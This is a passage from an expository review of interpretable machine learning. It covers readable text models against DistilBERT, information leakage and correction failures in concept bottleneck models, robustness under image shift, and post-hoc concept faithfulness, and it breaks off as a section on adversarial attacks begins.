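### A readable text model that lost less

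The clearest case in favour of a readable model comes from research on fake news. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) compared DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, to linear models that give one weight to each word or pair of words. The linear models use 50,000 of these terms, but a typical article contains only about 190, so a person can read the weights behind a typical prediction.

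Both kinds of model trained on the same articles, drawn from a popular dataset that combines genuine Reuters reports with articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed duplicates, subject labels and the name Reuters, then tested the models on a random sample, on later articles and on articles from sections not in the training data. The scores are average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, given as percentages. DistilBERT's scores for the random sample and the new sections are averages over five training runs.

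| Test articles | Best linear model | DistilBERT | DistilBERT's lead | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 99.95 | 100.00 | +0.05 | – |
| Later dates | 99.64 | 99.99 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| New sections | 94.75 | 86.10 | −8.65 | −8.70 |

The readable linear model tied with DistilBERT on familiar sections but clearly beat it on new ones. The gap was even larger at the cut-offs the models actually used. In the run that Verma reports in most detail, DistilBERT labelled about 77% of the genuine articles fake, compared with about 5.5% for the linear model. Much of that gap comes from a badly placed cut-off, but DistilBERT would have trailed even with the best one. Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem, because DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the familiar sections.

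Verma attributes the result to capacity. On this account, the larger model learned the publishers' styles more precisely, so its performance fell more when the styles changed. Reuters reports use words such as "said" and weekday names, while web articles use words such as "video" and "featured image".

Other results in the study fit that account less well. Among the readable models, logistic regression was more constrained than the best linear model and fitted the training data less tightly, but it lost 9.7 points on the new sections, compared with 5.2. Its score of 90.2 is still above DistilBERT's average, but DistilBERT's five runs had a standard deviation of 5.7 points and the best of them reached 92.3. Whether the readable model or the black box scores higher could therefore depend on which readable model is compared with which DistilBERT run.

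The text given to DistilBERT also kept punctuation and digits, while the linear models' text did not. Punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so it could have given DistilBERT one more misleading cue, although Verma argues that the difference can only have helped it. The study used a single small transformer and did not tune it, and a larger or better-trained one might do better.

In the last test, Verma ran the models on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The best linear model had an AUROC of 0.562 and DistilBERT 0.569. The gap is under one point, so the readable model matches the black box by the usual margin, but both did little better than guessing. No model was more accurate than labelling every statement true, which would have been right 56% of the time. The statements are far shorter than the training articles, which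 accounts for some of the failure.

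## Do concept bottleneck models use only the concepts they show?

A text classifier that receives only selected words cannot use the others. Concept bottleneck models are meant to offer a similar guarantee for images. They predict the label only from concepts such as "red wing", so a person who reads the concepts should know what the label is based on. But most of these models pass each concept on as a decimal rather than a yes or no, and the decimal can carry much more information than whether the concept is present. A model may therefore match a black box by using information it doesn't show.

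### How a score can mean more than its name

The three training schemes that Koh and colleagues tried differ in what the label predictor, the model's second step, learns from. In independent training it learns from human concept labels, and in sequential training from the outputs of a finished encoder. Joint training fits both steps at once by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much weight the concepts get.

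Suppose a dataset contains 100 birds of species A and 100 of species B, all with red wings. A predictor that uses only the true concept is right half the time, because wing color is the same in both species. Now suppose the encoder gives "red wing" a score of 0.83 for 90 of the A birds and 10 of the B birds, and 0.97 for all the others. Every score rounds to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor that predicts A below 0.9 and B above it classifies 90% of the birds correctly. A person who reads 0.83 will think the model is fairly sure the wing is red, while the label predictor uses that score as evidence for species A.

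Joint training encourages this. Compared with giving every bird 0.97, the two-level scores raise the average cross-entropy concept loss by about 0.08 and lower the label loss by about 0.37, so the total falls unless λ is above 4.7. Even a larger λ may not prevent leakage, because scores of 0.96 and 0.97 could carry the same information while adding much less to the concept loss. In sequential training, the encoder is trained without species labels, but if A's wings are slightly duller, A's scores may still differ, and the label predictor can learn from the difference. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on the human concept label, which is 1 for every bird, so it never learns to associate 0.83 with a species.

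Leakage can also make concept interventions lower accuracy, even when the corrections are true. If someone looks at each bird, confirms that the wing is red and sets the score to 1, the label predictor answers B every time, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 50%.

Soon after Koh and colleagues' paper, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) documented the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no" and should have been useless for predicting the label. The label predictor was still right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They attribute this to the scores, which depend on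 how far an image lies from the encoder's dividing line and so carry some information about the shape of every digit. The training was sequential, so the encoder was not trained to help predict the label.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that jointly trained models learn information about the label in the layers before the concept layer, and suggested that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. Even with independent training, the encoder may predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. They used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and for "leg colour" no map highlighted the leg under either joint or independent training. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and can mislead, so this is weaker evidence than the digit experiment.

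*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a remedy for leakage that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. A hard concept bottleneck model rounds each concept to yes or no before predicting the label, and an autoregressive version also models how concepts depend on one another. Rounding turns both 0.83 and 0.97 into yes, so the label predictor can't use the difference between them. Some leakage remains, because a label predictor fitted to rounded outputs can still learn from the encoder's mistakes, for instance if the encoder wrongly reports red wings mostly in one species. Combining rounding with independent training prevents this too, since the label predictor isn't trained on those mistakes.

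### What missing concepts cost

Leakage is easy to prevent, but many newer models are designed to encourage it because it improves accuracy. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on bird and animal photographs, first with all the annotated concepts and then with a random 25% of the bird concepts or 10% of the animal concepts. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

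| Model | Birds, all 112 concepts | Birds, 25% of concepts | Animals, all 85 concepts | Animals, 10% of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The black box uses no concepts, so its performance barely changes when concepts are missing. On birds, the plain CBM matches the black box when all the concepts are available but falls 15 points behind when three-quarters of them are missing. Because the CBM was jointly trained, its concept scores could leak extra information about the label, but a few scores between 0 and 1 evidently could not make up for the missing concepts.

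The other two models get around the shortage by adding capacity. A hybrid CBM adds unnamed activations alongside the concept scores. A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's predicted probability. The label predictor uses the blended lists. Training penalizes probabilities that don't match the human label, but nothing limits what else the lists contain. If a person corrects the probability to 1, the label predictor receives the whole "present" list, including any information the encoder has put there about the rest of the bird.

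These models match the black box again, and the concept embedding model beats it by 3 points with a quarter of the bird concepts. The comparison is not quite like for like, since the concept labels probably help the encoder during training and the black box never receives them. More importantly, these models use numbers that nobody can read to recover the accuracy that the plain CBM lost. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left a concept embedding model's accuracy essentially unchanged. If its accuracy hardly depends on how many concepts it has, the displayed concepts cannot account for most of its predictions.

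Concept accuracy does not reveal this. With a quarter of the concepts, the plain CBM, the hybrid and the embedding model recognised them about equally well, with average AUROCs of 88% to 89%.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the label that the predicted concepts add to the true ones:

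leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the label y. The first term is the uncertainty left after learning the true concepts c, and the second is the uncertainty left after also learning the predicted concepts ĉ. In the red-wing example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the scores reduce it to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

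With many concepts, nobody can calculate these entropies directly. Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets, then comparing how much probability each assigns to the right label. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate usually changed in the same direction as the true leakage. But it also depended on the type of classifier and was occasionally negative, even though leakage cannot be less than zero.

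Parisini and colleagues use two scores for individual concepts. The label-leakage score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does, and the other measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. The scores show differences that accuracy misses. In one test on images of simple 3D shapes, two models that differed only in λ both had perfect concept and label accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as the true concepts allow, while the other fell 67 points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label-leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes.

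Incomplete concept sets increased leakage in 14 of the 15 groups of models compared. Raw scores without upper or lower limits leaked more than probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and training often went wrong when λ was above about 10. When the label depended on the concepts in a way that a weighted sum could not express, models with a linear label predictor leaked more in seven of nine groups, apparently because the encoder did the missing calculation and put the result in the concept scores. Making the last layer simple enough to read may therefore make its inputs harder to interpret.

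A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* calculated Parisini and colleagues' label-leakage score for four kinds of model. A plain CBM scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and an energy-based CBM 0.002. The energy-based model's score is so low only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues examined the energy-based model's internal representation instead and found that, on one dataset, it kept as much information from outside the concepts as a black box did.

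*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes another check. It takes the few concepts whose true values correlate least with the label, then compares how well a simple classifier predicts the label from their true values and from their predicted values. If the predicted values work better, they must contain information beyond what the concept names describe.

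### Closing the hidden channel

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the name "bottleneck" was never accurate, because training requires each part of the concept layer to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single "red wing" unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the training objective.

Their clearest evidence comes from MPI3D, a set of artificial scenes in which the task was to identify an object's shape. The concepts described other properties of the scene and gave little information about shape. An ordinary CBM predicted every concept perfectly and the shape with 99.9% accuracy. Models that predicted shape from only the concepts' values scored about 24%. So most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from information that none of the concepts described.

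The paper proposes the minimal CBM, which adds a penalty for variation among images that share a concept value. The penalty pulls the internal score of every red-winged bird towards one fixed number and that of every other bird towards another, which would close the gap between 0.83 and 0.97. The table compares the strictest version of the minimal CBM with other models, using deliberately incomplete concept sets.

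| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary CBM | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive CBM, rounded concepts | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Minimal CBM, strictest | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

On the three sets of photographs, the ordinary CBM is at most half a point behind the black box, while both stricter models trail it by 1.6 to 3.9 points. The ordinary CBM does much better here than the plain CBM did with a quarter of the bird concepts. One likely reason is that the ordinary CBM passes on raw scores, which can carry more information than probabilities. It also kept more of the bird concepts, from 12 of 27 groups.

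The penalty works far better on artificial scenes than on photographs. The researchers measured the share of uncertainty about omitted, label-relevant factors that the concept layer removed beyond what the concepts explain. On MPI3D, this share fell from 28% in the ordinary CBM to zero in the strictest minimal CBM. It fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on birds. The milder penalty stayed within about a point of the black box on all three sets of photographs, but it reduced the share even less. So nobody has yet shown that, on photographs, this method can match the black box while keeping the extra information out of the concept layer.

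### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Annotating concepts is expensive, and nobody can list every concept that a future task will need, so real concept sets are almost always incomplete. The full bird dataset is an exception because Koh and colleagues processed its annotations to give each species its own fixed profile of concepts, so the concepts determine the species. A plain CBM's parity on that dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary annotations.

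Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the hidden part of the representation keeps all the information about the label that the concepts miss. Localisation means that everything a concept contributes to the label is in the component that a person changes when correcting that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, if corrections are localised and the label predictor is flexible enough, minimising the label loss with all concepts set to their true values is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Designers can add this intervention loss to the training of any concept-based model. The theorem assumes localisation but doesn't show that training produces it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation tends to follow because networks favour simple solutions, and experiments give this some support.

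The main experiment is bird classification with only 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM with a hidden channel of 500 unnamed activations, trained with a heavy weight on the intervention loss, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without a hidden channel. The two models recognised concepts about equally well. The hybrid's accuracy also rose with simulated corrections, so leakage does not necessarily make corrections useless. Averaged over the whole series of corrections, its accuracy was higher than the independent CBM's. Large hybrids trained without the intervention loss hardly responded to corrections.

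The hybrid may not be as readable. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds (4.5). But the largest weights can be a small part of the total. For example, five concepts that each add 2 to a species' score contribute 10, while 500 hidden activations that each add 0.05 contribute 25. The hybrid is almost 26 points more accurate, which suggests that the hidden activations decide many cases.

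Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is more useful from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one. The second point is reasonable, but the first confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the bird's true species. A leak-free model with missing concepts predicts less well and cannot explain the true species, but the concepts it shows fully explain its prediction because the label predictor uses nothing else. The hybrid matches the black box, but its concepts leave out part of what it computes, so they do not fully explain its predictions.

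It matters where the leak occurs. If the extra information is inside the "red wing" score, the score's name is misleading, and readers can't tell this from what the model shows them. A separate hidden channel can leave the names accurate, and if the last layer is linear, the model could report how much of each prediction came from that channel. Readers would then know how much the channel contributed, but not what information it carried. Adding a channel doesn't guarantee that the named concepts will be free of other information, though. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model two of three independent concepts and a spare unit for the third. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still carried information about concepts other than their own.

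### Corrections that make predictions worse

Good performance after a correction is also weaker evidence than it looks. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models, which are trained with random corrections, can learn to put more label information into the list that matches the concept's true value than into the other list. They saw this on two of five datasets, one of them a bird dataset. A correction may therefore help partly because it selects a more informative list, not only because the model uses the concept as an expert would.

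Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions do not make corrections safe. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and still get worse by any amount when someone corrects a concept.

The proof builds such a model, and a numerical example shows how it fails. Let the label be C + 10U, where C is a known concept, U is a factor missing from the concept set, and each is 0 or 1. The hidden channel stores whether U differs from the encoder's prediction of C, rather than U itself. Suppose C and U are both 1, so the label is 11, but the encoder predicts that C is 0. The hidden channel then contains "different", and the label predictor correctly computes that U is 1 and outputs 10, which is off by 1. If a person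 then corrects C to 1, the hidden channel still contains "different", so the label predictor computes that U is 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10.

If the encoder is wrong about C only 1% of the time, the hidden channel keeps about 92% of the information that the concept misses, yet correcting all the encoder's mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. This example proves that the definition of benign leakage is too weak, but it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss measures the error after correction, so it would penalise this model heavily.

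That loss covers only the case where every concept is correct, but someone using a model with dozens of concepts will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds with 80 sets of 50 concepts, using 512 random orders of correction for each model. Hybrid CBMs trained without the intervention loss were worse, on average, after all the concepts had been corrected than before any had. With the loss they were slightly better, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. Harm was more common when the concept set left more of the label unexplained.

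The researchers then added a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The rises are small, and an order counts as harmful even if its rise is tiny. But the rises are averaged over all the test images, so a correction on a single bird image could do much more damage than the average.

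Leakage is harmless to someone who corrects concepts only if no correction, alone or combined with others, makes the prediction worse. Training can bring a model closer to that standard without reducing its accuracy, but half of the tested correction orders still failed to meet it, even on ordinary test images. When the images shift, the hidden channel can also carry unfamiliar values that no correction removes, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

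## Do concept bottleneck models hold up when images shift?

The hidden channels that help concept bottleneck models match black boxes on ordinary images can harm their performance on unfamiliar ones. When images shift, the encoder may misread a concept, which a person can correct. The hidden channel may also take on values that were absent from the label predictor's training, and nobody can correct those. Most of the studies below compare concept-based models only with each other, but on one well-known test that included a standard network, the bottleneck models did better.

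### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the failure of the hidden channel "leakage poisoning". Suppose a model adds up a score and predicts bird species A if the total is positive and species B if it is negative. A red wing contributes +2 and the lack of one contributes −2. A hidden channel adds between −1 and +1, depending on what else the network has picked up from the photograph.

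Now the model gets a noisy photograph of a class A bird. The encoder misses the red wing, so that concept contributes −2 instead of +2. The noise also pushes the hidden channel's output to −6, far outside its usual range. The total is −8, so the model predicts B. An expert who can still see the wing through the noise corrects the concept, which raises the total to 2 − 6 = −4, but the model still predicts B. The expert can't correct the hidden channel, because it has no name and nobody knows what its value should be.

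A plain CBM has only the concept term, and the correction sets it to +2, the value it would have for a clean photograph. Each correction replaces a value computed from the image with a constant, so once every concept has been corrected, the image no longer affects the prediction. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects the right list of numbers for the concept but does not repair those numbers, which the network still computes from the noisy image.

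The researchers trained models on clean images, then changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test image to zero or the maximum. The table shows accuracy after someone has corrected every concept. The residual post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network, along with a side channel that makes up for what the concepts miss.

| Images | Model | Hidden channel | Clean images | Noisy images |
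|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Plain CBM | No | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Birds | Residual post-hoc CBM | Yes | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Plain CBM | No | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Concept embedding model | Yes | 90.6% | 75.3% |

The plain CBM's 98% accuracy on noisy birds assumes that a person supplies all 28 groups of concepts, which in this dataset practically identify the species. It is more realistic to assume that a person corrects only some of the groups. Correcting 40% of them (about 11) raises accuracy on noisy birds from 14.4% to 77.6% for the plain CBM and from 4.3% to 18.7% for the residual model.

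The plain CBM starts at 14.4%, down from 71.0% on clean photographs, so it avoids leakage poisoning, but the shift still hurts it. A black box might well have collapsed too, as the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues tested did on pixelated photographs. However, the paper tabulates results under noise only for concept-based models, and its black-box figures are for ordinary images, so this experiment doesn't show whether the concept-based models lost more than a black box would.

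Correcting more concepts made even some plain CBMs, which have no separate channel, less accurate. This happened when the concept set was incomplete and the models passed on raw scores instead of probabilities.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard that they call bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some of the concepts, on any kind of image, the model should satisfy

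accuracy of the corrected model ≥ accuracy of the best guess from the corrected concepts alone

On noisy bird images, the plain CBM reaches 98% accuracy from the concepts alone. The residual model has the same concepts but gets only 50.3%, so it would be more accurate if it ignored the image.

They also argue that this standard conflicts with matching a black box when concepts are missing. A model can make up for missing concepts only if information still flows from the image to the label after a correction, but it has to block that flow to hold up when images shift.

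### A channel that closes when the model is unsure

Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), tries to keep the channel open on familiar images and close it on unfamiliar ones. It relies on the observation that concept predictions became much less certain on noisy images. For each concept, the model learns a fixed list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds a list computed from the image, scaled down according to how unsure the model is:

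list used = fixed list + (1 − H(p)) × list computed from the image

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H is its entropy, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 1 when p is 0.5. If the predicted probability that a wing is red is 99%, H is 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of the image's contribution. At 60%, H is 0.97 and the model keeps 3%. The model then blends the resulting "present" and "absent" lists as older concept embedding models do.

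The fixed lists have to be good enough to work alone, so training adds a third term to the usual loss:

label loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × label loss using only the true concepts and the fixed lists

During training, the researchers also drop the image's contribution at random so that the label predictor can work without it. They then recalibrate the concept probabilities on held-out images, because an overconfident model would leave the channel open when it should be closed.

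MixCEM's gain is modest when no one corrects its concepts. With a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM and the older concept embedding model both classify about 74.5% of clean bird photographs correctly. With 5% noise, MixCEM gets 29.7% right and the older model 24.1%. Beyond 10% noise, MixCEM is no better than the other concept-based models until someone starts correcting concepts.

When concepts are corrected, MixCEM can do much better than the older model, by up to about 48 percentage points on noisy animal photographs with only nine concepts. It also did better on images that the researchers had blurred, rotated or shrunk. In another test, the models were trained on handwritten digits to judge whether the sum of 11 digits passed a threshold, then tested on photographs of house numbers. With all the available concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than the older model's,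 but only about 3 points higher than that of a rival, ProbCBM, which represents concepts in a more constant way.

MixCEM still loses accuracy when the animal photographs are noisy. With all nine concepts corrected, it got 98.0% of clean images and 83.7% of noisy ones right, while a post-hoc CBM without a hidden channel got 73.8% of both. So MixCEM kept some useful hidden information under noise but lost more than half of its advantage over the post-hoc CBM. On CIFAR-10 it fell below the minimum standard, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. They also warn that the method may fail if a shift makes a concept unrecognisable even to an expert, since nobody can then correct it.

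Another weakness follows from the formula, because the gate closes only if the concept predictions become uncertain. Random noise makes them uncertain, but a shift that leaves the bird clearly visible may not. In that case, anything else the channel carries can still affect the predicted label.

### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

A change of background is one such shift. For their TravelingBirds test, Koh and colleagues placed the familiar bird photographs on new backgrounds, matching each species with one type of scene during training and changing the scene in the test images. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear on aircraft carriers in the training images and in saunas in the test images. A model that has learned to identify the species by the aircraft carrier does very well on the training images but poorly on the test images.

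When birds were placed on new backgrounds, all of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models misclassified fewer of them than a standard network did. On the original photographs, the standard network had made slightly fewer errors than their jointly trained bottleneck. This is the best evidence for concept bottlenecks under shift, because it compares them with a black box on the same altered images.

The bottleneck probably helps because species share concepts. Black wings belong to many species, which appear on many backgrounds, so no single background identifies black wings as well as it identifies a species. But nothing forces the encoder to use the bird rather than the background. Every yellow-headed blackbird in the training set has an aircraft carrier behind it, so the encoder could use the ship to predict the head colour. If sharing is the reason, the bottleneck should help less with concepts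 that only one or two species have.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later used the same test, and their discussion ranks only concept-based models. With the complete set of concepts and no corrections, MixCEM was less accurate on relocated birds than plain CBMs, hybrid CBMs and ProbCBM. They suggest that constant representations of concepts, as in plain CBMs and ProbCBM, keep out information about the background. This explains the hybrid's good result less well, because the hybrid has a hidden channel that could carry that information. With only a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM did best. After all of those concepts were corrected, it was more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections.

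Black boxes can fail badly on shifted images, which leaves interpretable models plenty of room to do better. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. It recognised a peafowl in all 1,000 generated pictures. When the pictures also included firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of them and answered "fire truck" in 93.4%. They didn't test concept bottleneck models, but they note that a concept layer can learn such false associations too.

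The Waterbirds data provide another test of changed backgrounds, but without a black box for comparison. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual linear last step of a CBM with an additive model that fits a curve to each concept. The concept scores came from CLIP, and each class could use only a limited number of concepts. The test images include many birds on mismatched backgrounds. The table gives accuracy with both classes weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

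| Concepts per class | Linear last step | Hoeffding CBM | EBM as the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.2% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 70.4% | 71.9% |

Bénard and colleagues take their model's lead over the linear version as a sign that it generalises better. The evidence for that is thin, because they give no score for birds on their usual backgrounds. Their model also beats the linear version on ImageNet, where they describe no shift, by 60.5% to 41.2% with five concepts per class, so its curves may simply fit CLIP's scores better on any images. The table does show that a last step short enough to read can leave a model not far above guessing, and that the choice of readable model matters a good deal at that size.

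### A shortcut through colour

When a model fails because it treats a coincidence as a cause, one response is to specify which concepts cause which. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) arranges the concepts in a graph, so that "smoker" can influence "bronchitis" but not the other way round. An algorithm proposes links from the data, and a language model with access to background documents settles the doubtful ones by majority vote over ten queries per link. Each concept that has causes in the graph is a weighted sum of its direct causes, and a neural network sets the weights separately for each image.

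One test of this used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and in training every odd digit was green. The colours were reversed in the test, so every even digit was green. The algorithm had proposed a link between colour and oddness, and the language model had correctly removed it.

Every model still failed, including the one with the corrected graph. A graph constrains how a model uses concepts, but the encoder still has to get those concepts from the pixels, and it had learned the colour shortcut too. The corrected graph helped only when the researchers supplied the true digit. That raised the model's accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model tested, whereas supplying the true colour had no effect.

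This success is narrow, because a person who supplies the digit has almost told the model whether it is odd. A model that always derived the answer correctly from the digit would score 100%. The missing 10% may come from the weights, which still depend on the image after a correction.

Those weights also carry information that the concepts don't. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a synthetic dataset about lung disease, the accuracy of a plain CBM with a linear last step dropped to 56.0%. Their model still reached 70.8%, close to an opaque network's 71.0%, so it must have been getting extra information from the input by a route other than the remaining concepts. They acknowledge that the encoder's internal values can fall outside the range seen in training and that this may affect every later step, a weakness much like leakage poisoning.

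In the main results, the opaque network scored 91.2% on ordinary coloured digits, while the graph model scored 94.2%. Those results don't include a score for the opaque network on the reversed colours. If it had learned the same shortcut as the graph model, it would have failed on them too, and both models would have had similarly poor accuracy.

### Concepts learned from other images

Besides the shifts after training discussed so far, there can be a shift during training, between the images used to teach a model its concepts and the images it has to classify. Few datasets come with concept labels, so developers often build post-hoc CBMs. They freeze a trained network and use a separate set of images with concept labels to learn which patterns of internal activity correspond to concepts such as "striped" or "red". They then train a classifier to predict an image's class from its concept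 scores, which measure how strongly those patterns appear.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the concepts keep their meaning. It used artificial images of objects, such as a red striped square, for which the true concepts are known. Each task image showed one object. The concepts came from these same images, from pictures with several objects, or from very different pictures such as abstract patterns. The last column gives the results when the researchers replace the trained last step with the rule that would be right if the concept scores meant what their names say.

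| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the source | Concept accuracy on the task | Final accuracy | Final accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

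All four models have perfect final accuracy, so accuracy alone does not reveal that the last model's scores for "striped" and "red" no longer track stripes and redness well enough to identify the object. The trained last step compensates by learning what the mislabelled scores indicate. For example, if the "striped" score tends to be high for dotted squares, the last step can learn to treat a high score as a sign of a dotted square.

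This differs from leakage because these scores may contain no hidden extra information and still measure the wrong thing. Rounding every score to yes or no would not help, because the answer itself is wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that either problem can occur without the other.

The second row of the table is a milder case. On the task images, 30% of the concept judgements were wrong, yet the correct rule still worked almost perfectly. The learned direction for each concept was nearly identical to the true one, so probably only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" had moved. A developer could correct the cut-off with a few labelled images.

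They also offer a way to spot the problem without concept labels for the task. It starts from a known bound on how badly a predictor can do on new data:

concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the source + d/2 + smaller terms

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

The developer finds ε by training a simple classifier to tell source images from task images by the network's internal activity, then measuring its error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and d is 0, so the concepts should carry over. If it makes no errors, d is 2 and the bound rules out no level of concept error. The formula guarantees nothing about very different images, but it can still rank possible sources. Across pairs of the four image sets, the correlation between d and the measured increase in concept error after the move was above 0.9. The bound also assumes that a concept means the same thing in both collections,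 which may not be true if different people labelled them.

Some developers avoid a second image collection by having an image-text model label the concepts in the task images, as Oikarinen and colleagues did for ImageNet. This moves the shift into the labelling model. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that labelling mistakes do no harm on average if

E[(given label − true label) × activation] = 0

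for every unit of the frozen network, where E is the average over images. Random mistakes satisfy this. When the researchers flipped 25% of the true labels at random, the learned concepts were still 98% accurate. Systematic mistakes do not. If the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors line up with the network's response to water, and "boat" comes to mean water.

On the artificial objects, concepts learned from CLIP's labels were only 56% accurate. Concepts learned from the labels of Grounding DINO, an object detector trained on natural photographs, were 85% accurate, but applying the correct rule to them identified just 4% of the objects, compared with the 3% expected from guessing. The detector seldom recognised the concepts in geometric shapes on a white background, but concept accuracy was still high because most concepts were absent, so labelling them absent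 was usually right. In both cases, the trained last step brought final accuracy back to at least 99%.

Final accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts on natural images too. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, post-hoc CBMs with the usual concept sources did only marginally better than models whose "concepts" were random combinations of the network's internal values. With enough random combinations, a last step can recover most of the original network's information. A post-hoc CBM can therefore come close to its black-box backbone's accuracy even if its concepts are no more meaningful than random combinations. To find out whether the "striped" concept still detects stripes, someone has to test it on labelled images from the place where the model will be used.

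## Are interpretable models harder to fool?

An attacker searches for the small change to an image that does the most damage. An interpretable model gives the attacker two targets, the prediction and the explanation. For example, a slight change to an X-ray of a healthy knee can make the model report severe arthritis. A different change can leave the grade correct but make the model list a large bone spur that isn't there, and a doctor who trusts the list might treat the patient for it. A model can resist one kind of attack and fail under the other. A black box has no built-in explanation to attack, so only attacks on the prediction allow a direct comparison with interpretable models.

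### Why readability might help or hurt

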